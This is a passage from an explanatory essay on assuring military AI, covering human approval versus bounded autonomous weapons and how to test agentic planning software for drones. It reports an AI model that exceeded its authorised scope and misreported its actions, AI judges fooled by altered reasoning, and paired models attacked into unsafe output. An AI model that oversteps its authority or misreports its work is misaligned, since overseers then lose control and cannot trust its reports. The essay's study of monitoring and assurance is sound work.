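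Such guidance helps only if programmes follow it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on 10 Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, and that officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. This may improve, since some projects were at an early stage, but without monitoring nobody would notice if the rate of 1 in 200 rose to 1 in 20.

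### The British rules

Britain's 2022 policy statement requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can also exercise control by setting the weapon's limits beforehand, so the policy doesn't always require live supervision. Terminal guidance and a tightly bounded search could both meet the requirement.

JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, turns that policy into instructions for anyone who develops or uses AI in British defence. It applies five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also requires each major part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for AI, and requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

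These duties are in addition to the safety case and the legal review. They overlap with both, since a team can't demonstrate reliability without the test results that a safety case needs. The overlap is useful if all three use the same evidence, but dangerous if each reviewer assumes that another has checked the error rate.

### The argument for human approval

People who want a human to approve every strike can argue that the difference between a target and a civilian often depends on context that no list of target types captures. A tank crew may be climbing out to surrender, or men digging beside a road may be repairing a water pipe. A person who notices something odd can refuse to approve the strike even if no rule covers the case. This argument does not depend on humans making few mistakes.

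Requiring approval, even from a mediocre operator, can also stop one software error from being repeated across many drones. If an update makes the software mistake a type of bus for a troop carrier, every drone that strikes without approval will attack any such bus it finds. Operators also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one in the same hour, unless they rely on the same display.

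The moral objection is that nobody should die in an attack unless a person has judged the specific attack and target to be justified and will answer for it. Even a weapon with a perfect record would fail this requirement if it attacked without that judgment, so testing cannot refute the objection, and a safety case does not address it.

But a person must be able to refuse in practice. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told members of Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The person may lack the time, information or authority to challenge the software, and automation bias makes it easier to agree. So the position is persuasive only if it requires tested supervision, which entails delays and extra staff.

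### The argument for a bounded weapon

Supporters of bounded weapons can argue that an operator is a poor last safeguard when she has to choose a target from a broken video feed while another drone hunts her. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief's article. CNAS adds that mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to one analysis, and that people made most of those mistakes. The human share of the mistakes is weaker evidence against human operators than it looks, because people were making nearly all of the identifications.

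A better argument is that a bounded weapon lets people make the decision before launch, when they have time to think. Planners can study the area, find out who lives there, consult a lawyer and cancel the attack. They can also choose an area where there is almost nothing to hit by mistake. Defenders facing massed drones may also have no time to approve each interception. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor attacks incoming drones without individual approval, because waiting could lead to more deaths than a mistaken interception.

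Suppose a hurried operator wrongly approves 1 strike in 50. Suppose also that a bounded weapon searches an evacuated area containing an average of 0.1 harmless vehicles, and mistakes 1 in 200 harmless vehicles for targets. The weapon would then hit a harmless vehicle in about 1 mission in 2,000, an error rate 40 times lower than the operator's.

If a convoy of 20 refugee vehicles enters the area after launch, the weapon has about a 9.5% chance of attacking at least one of them, almost five times the operator's error rate. By this arithmetic, the bounded weapon is safer overall as long as such a convoy appears in fewer than about 1 mission in 5. That is plausible over deep water or a sealed minefield, but not near a road that civilians are using to escape. The weapon cannot detect that its planners misjudged the area.

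The case for bounded weapons is therefore strongest when the targets are machines in places where civilians rarely go. It is much weaker for attacks on people, because a soldier and a farmer can look the same to a sensor and anyone may walk into the area. An operator with good video, enough time and a working link should do better in those attacks. Designers can also combine bounds with human control by limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time, and requiring an operator's approval whenever the link allows it.

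The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A ban on unpredictable weapons would turn a safety question into a legal one, because a government would need evidence of how its weapon behaves to show that the ban did not apply.

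Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva gave experts two years to draft an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

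The Pentagon intends to choose which autonomous systems it buys in quantity based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance," according to an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is more realistic than any test range, but units record the vehicles they destroy more readily than the mistakes they make. It took a forensic investigation to suggest how the drone in Zaporizhzhia chose its target. If nobody investigates 9 in 10 wrongful strikes, a weapon that hits the wrong target 1 time in 50 will appear to do so 1 time in 500. A careless operator's error rate will be understated in the same way.

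## Software agents that plan the mission

People choose the search area and the kind of target for even the most independent strike drone. A software agent can propose the area, the target and the aircraft. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to scan intelligence feeds and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds", as Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

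A person would therefore stay in the loop, but the safety argument could no longer rely on a known mission. Engineers can measure a fixed route before they write the safety case, but an agent proposes its plans afterwards, so the argument has to cover every plan the agent could produce.

### What makes software an agent

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. Software is more of an agent the more it acts without direct human intervention, responds to its surroundings, takes the initiative towards an objective, and works with people and other systems. An ordinary route planner calculates a route from inputs its designers listed. An agent told to survey an area by noon might choose which databases to query, hand part of the work to other agents, change its priorities when the weather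 worsens, and keep notes for the next survey.

They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can list the system's inputs, that its objective stays fixed, and that a component behaves the same way once engineers have built it into a larger system. Agents weaken all eight assumptions, so a test result can be accurate and still provide little support for a claim about the system in service.

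Each step of an agent's work becomes the input to the next, so an error in one step can carry through to the final plan. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps to produce a plan, each step has a 99% chance of being sound, and one bad step spoils the plan. Only about 74% of its plans would be sound, even though the agent would score 99% on a test of single steps.

Richard and colleagues drew these conclusions from documents and the known properties of agents, without testing an agent. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have better methods. Their study is therefore better evidence of gaps in public testing guidance than of how often a military agent would fail.

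### Ten claims in place of one

They conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim that a whole agentic system will behave acceptably. They propose ten narrower claims instead:

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Admitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works within a bounded mission | Scenarios sampled from a declared operating domain | Enemies make the domain hard to state in advance |
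| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Review of each recorded step | Nobody can fully specify correct open-ended reasoning |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against formal rules before they happen | Rule languages and verified policies | A goal in ordinary language is vaguer than a provable rule |
| Testers can separate a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs from the same starting point, then monitoring in service | A good average can hide severe local instability |
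| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and controlled changes to the agent's memory | Developers rarely record where each memory came from |
| Authorised corrections take effect everywhere in time | Tests of deletion and rollback, and comparison with a frozen copy | Damage builds up before a correction reaches every copy |
| Confidence in single agents still holds for the whole team | Tests and simulated attacks on the whole team | Attack testing is immature and covers only chosen scenarios |
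| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages and structured handovers | Handover protocols are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Known faults planted where one agent hands work to another | Checks catch malformed messages but not well-formed wrong ones |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that arise only in the team | Monitoring of how the agents behave together | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

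In place of a known mission, the first claim sets limits on what the agent can do. For a survey agent, the claim might be that it proposes daytime routes for up to three drones of one type inside one closed area, and cannot launch the drones or move the boundary. Richard and colleagues propose the kind of evidence used in automated driving, where developers declare an operating domain and sample scenarios from it. They admit that roads, weather and speeds are much easier to specify than battlefield conditions.

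This claim is easier to prove for actions that the agent has no software connection to perform. An agent can use any authority its connections provide, whether or not a commander granted it. But if the survey agent has no connection to the file that defines the boundary, engineers don't need to test whether it would change the file. That evidence is valid only until somebody connects the agent to another tool.

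The second claim is harder to support because people can't read every step of a long record. Developers can use another AI model as a judge, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which altering only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

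Testing each agent separately isn't enough. In one experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which produced such outputs less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment didn't involve a military planning system, but it shows why a safety case for a team of agents needs evidence about the whole team.

### An illustrative survey in which one drone fails

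Suppose three drones, A, B and C, are photographing a closed area 6 km square. Each has its own north-south strip, 2 km wide, with ten parallel flight lines and an emergency landing site at the centre. Each line, including its turn, takes 6 km of flying. A drone can fly 90 km on a full battery and must keep 10 km in reserve. After each has flown five lines, B, in the middle strip, develops a fault and lands at its own site. An agent then proposes how A and C should finish the survey.

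The safety case for the original plan had to cover three routes. It must now cover any plan the agent could propose:

| Claim | With three fixed routes | With any plan from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Engineers measure each route once | Every plan leaves both drones their 10 km reserve |
| Area | Engineers compare three routes with the map | Every line and turn stays inside the closed area |
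| Separation | Each drone has its own strip | Drones that share a strip stay at least 300 metres apart |
| Fallback state | Each drone has its own landing site | Each drone can reach a free site from every point on its route |

A and C each have 50 km of flying left before they reach their reserve, enough for eight lines. Fifteen lines remain, so one drone must fly eight and the other seven. Even if both keep their own lines, there are about 133 trillion ways to share out B's lines and choose the order and direction in which to fly all fifteen.

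The claim that the drone stays inside its area has to cover the turns. A turn between lines 200 metres apart extends about 100 metres past the ends of the lines, so the drone could leave the area even if every straight line is inside it.

Separation used to follow from the layout of the strips, but now it also depends on timing. Suppose a plan brings A and C within 700 metres of each other. If C is 25 seconds late at 20 m/s, it will be 500 metres from its planned position, and the gap could shrink to 200 metres.

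The fallback claim is the most restrictive. On the original routes, no drone was more than 3.2 km from its landing site. B now occupies the middle site. If B's remaining lines are in the eastern half of its strip, the end of the farthest one is about 3.5 km from C's site. If a drone with a failing motor can fly only 3.3 km, none of the 133 trillion plans is acceptable, and the agent would have to leave the ends of some lines unphotographed.

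### What a rule checker can verify

Engineers don't have to test all those plans if a separate program checks each proposed plan before the drones follow it, much as a runtime monitor checks a learned flight controller.

BAE Systems has proposed such a layer for teams of military drones in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), by its technology director, Robert Merryweather. The layer would be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input, and would check every proposed action against rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies, geofences and operational boundaries. Merryweather gives no test results.

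Using a separate checker is better than telling the agent to stay within bounds. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after tests in which it sometimes exceeded its authorised scope and did not always report its actions accurately, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

For the survey, the checker can verify range, boundaries and landing sites with simple arithmetic. It has to check the whole plan, because A's and C's routes might each be acceptable alone but bring the drones too close together. It must also keep checking during the flight, since either drone may fall behind schedule. If it rejects every proposal, the drones need a preset response, such as landing at their own sites before they start using their reserves.

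The arithmetic is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If ageing has cut A's battery capacity by 5% and the checker uses the original figure, it will approve eight lines even though they use 2.5 km of the reserve.

A missing rule is harder to find. Suppose the agent proposes a plan that meets all four claims in the table, but two soldiers have driven into the middle strip to collect the broken drone, B. The checker's map still shows the strip as empty. An experienced planner would probably ask who was fetching B. Engineers could add a rule that no drone may fly over a strip until an officer confirms that it is clear, but only if they think of the hazard.

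Whether the other drones should continue also depends on why B failed. Suppose there is an even chance that the cause was a bad batch of batteries that all three drones share. If it was, A and C each have a 1 in 5 chance of failing before they finish. If it wasn't, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Overall, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%, yet a plan that sends both on longer flights could pass every rule. A rule that all drones must land after an unexplained failure would be easy to check, but many surveys would be abandoned unnecessarily.

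Rules about military purpose are harder still to write, as in the example of the escort that chased decoys. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving two units, a maintenance unit and a unit that is screening the main force. Moving the second would expose the main force an hour before it attacked. A checker that checks only whether the agent may move each unit would treat both proposals as ordinary reassignments. BAE's proposed check for human authorisation can confirm that an officer approved the second move, but not that the officer noticed the unit was screening the main force.

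*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for such systems. It proposes extending conventional safety methods and combining the extensions in a single framework, which it says "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. This caution is justified, because stronger evidence for one part of an argument can't make up for uncertainty in another. If a proof shows that the survey checker misapplies its rules less than once in a million plans, but the rules omit a serious hazard in 1 plan in 500, about 1 plan in 500 is still dangerous. A better proof would barely reduce that risk, but asking the people who recover broken drones might help identify the missing hazards.

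### Evidence that goes out of date

An agent's behaviour can change without a software update. After B fails because of a faulty battery, the survey agent might store a mistaken note that the middle strip has dangerous winds. The next month it would route drones away from that strip and closer to a village at the edge of the area. Nobody would repeat the tests, because the version number would be the same.

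Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it some of the same inputs as the agent in service. The two will sometimes disagree by chance, so testers must first measure how often two frozen copies disagree. If the frozen copies choose different routes in about 15 of 50 cases, 16 disagreements with the agent in service could easily be chance, but 40 would suggest that its memory has changed its behaviour. Erasing the memory would restore the tested system but also remove anything useful the agent had learned.

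The decision to field an agent therefore has to be kept under review, with conditions under which the evidence expires. When engineers change a rule or a model, they also need to update the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a tool that does some of this automatically by converting results from PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities within a model, into assurance arguments. The tool could keep the survey's safety case consistent with its model, but somebody would still have to add the recovery team to the model.

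US Army Cyber Command is already extending the authority of its agents on computer networks in stages. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said in October 2026 that a human was still in the loop for all the agents' work, while staff decided daily and weekly what the agents could do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Staff also retrain the agents when necessary, which may improve them but makes earlier results weaker evidence. If an agent completes 300 tasks without an error, staff can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is no more than about 1 in 100. If they retrained it after every 50 tasks, and only results from the latest version count, they can claim only that the rate is no more than about 1 in 17.

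### Two decision loops

Richard and colleagues list an eighth assumption, that a person can effectively supervise the system, but propose no claims for it. They call this the largest gap, because the evidence must come from experiments with human operators. Until those experiments are done, they say, commitments to human oversight rest on an operator's presence. The gap is serious for Agent Network, because its public assurances depend on human judgement.

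*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to find likely failures during design. The method starts from the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making in which someone observes, orients, decides and acts. The person and the machine each have a loop, possibly at very different speeds. Analysts draw the loops side by side and mark each point where information passes between them. They then ask what could go wrong at each point, first in general terms and then for the particular system, and trace the causes and effects.

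In the survey, one such point is where the supervisor reads the agent's proposed plan. Larwood and colleagues suggest asking how accurate the machine's output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, and how much it changes after a small change in the input. For example, A needs 48 km of available range to fly eight lines, so if its estimate wavers between 47 and 49 km, the agent may keep switching the eighth line between A and C. If the plan changes every 40 seconds and the supervisor needs 90 seconds to check it, the supervisor can never finish.

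Engineers could reduce the switching by giving A only seven lines until its estimate rises above 50 km. Without such a fix, the supervisor might start to ignore the agent, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse, or approve plans without understanding them, which they class as misuse. Both could result from the same fault, so training the supervisor to trust the agent either more or less would not correct it.

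The paper's worked example is an invented air traffic control assistant, and analysts must choose their own method for tracing failures. The approach can therefore identify hazards to include in a safety case, but it can't show how often they will occur or whether a remedy works.

Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept, and Richard and colleagues want a record of every rejection and the reason for it. Approval rates alone are hard to interpret. If 1 plan in 100 is bad, there is about a 13% chance that none of the first 200 is bad. A supervisor who catches every bad plan would then approve all 200, and so would a supervisor who approves everything. To tell the two apart, testers would have to stage bad plans, as they would stage false warnings for Patriot crews, and stop the drones from flying any that the supervisor approves.
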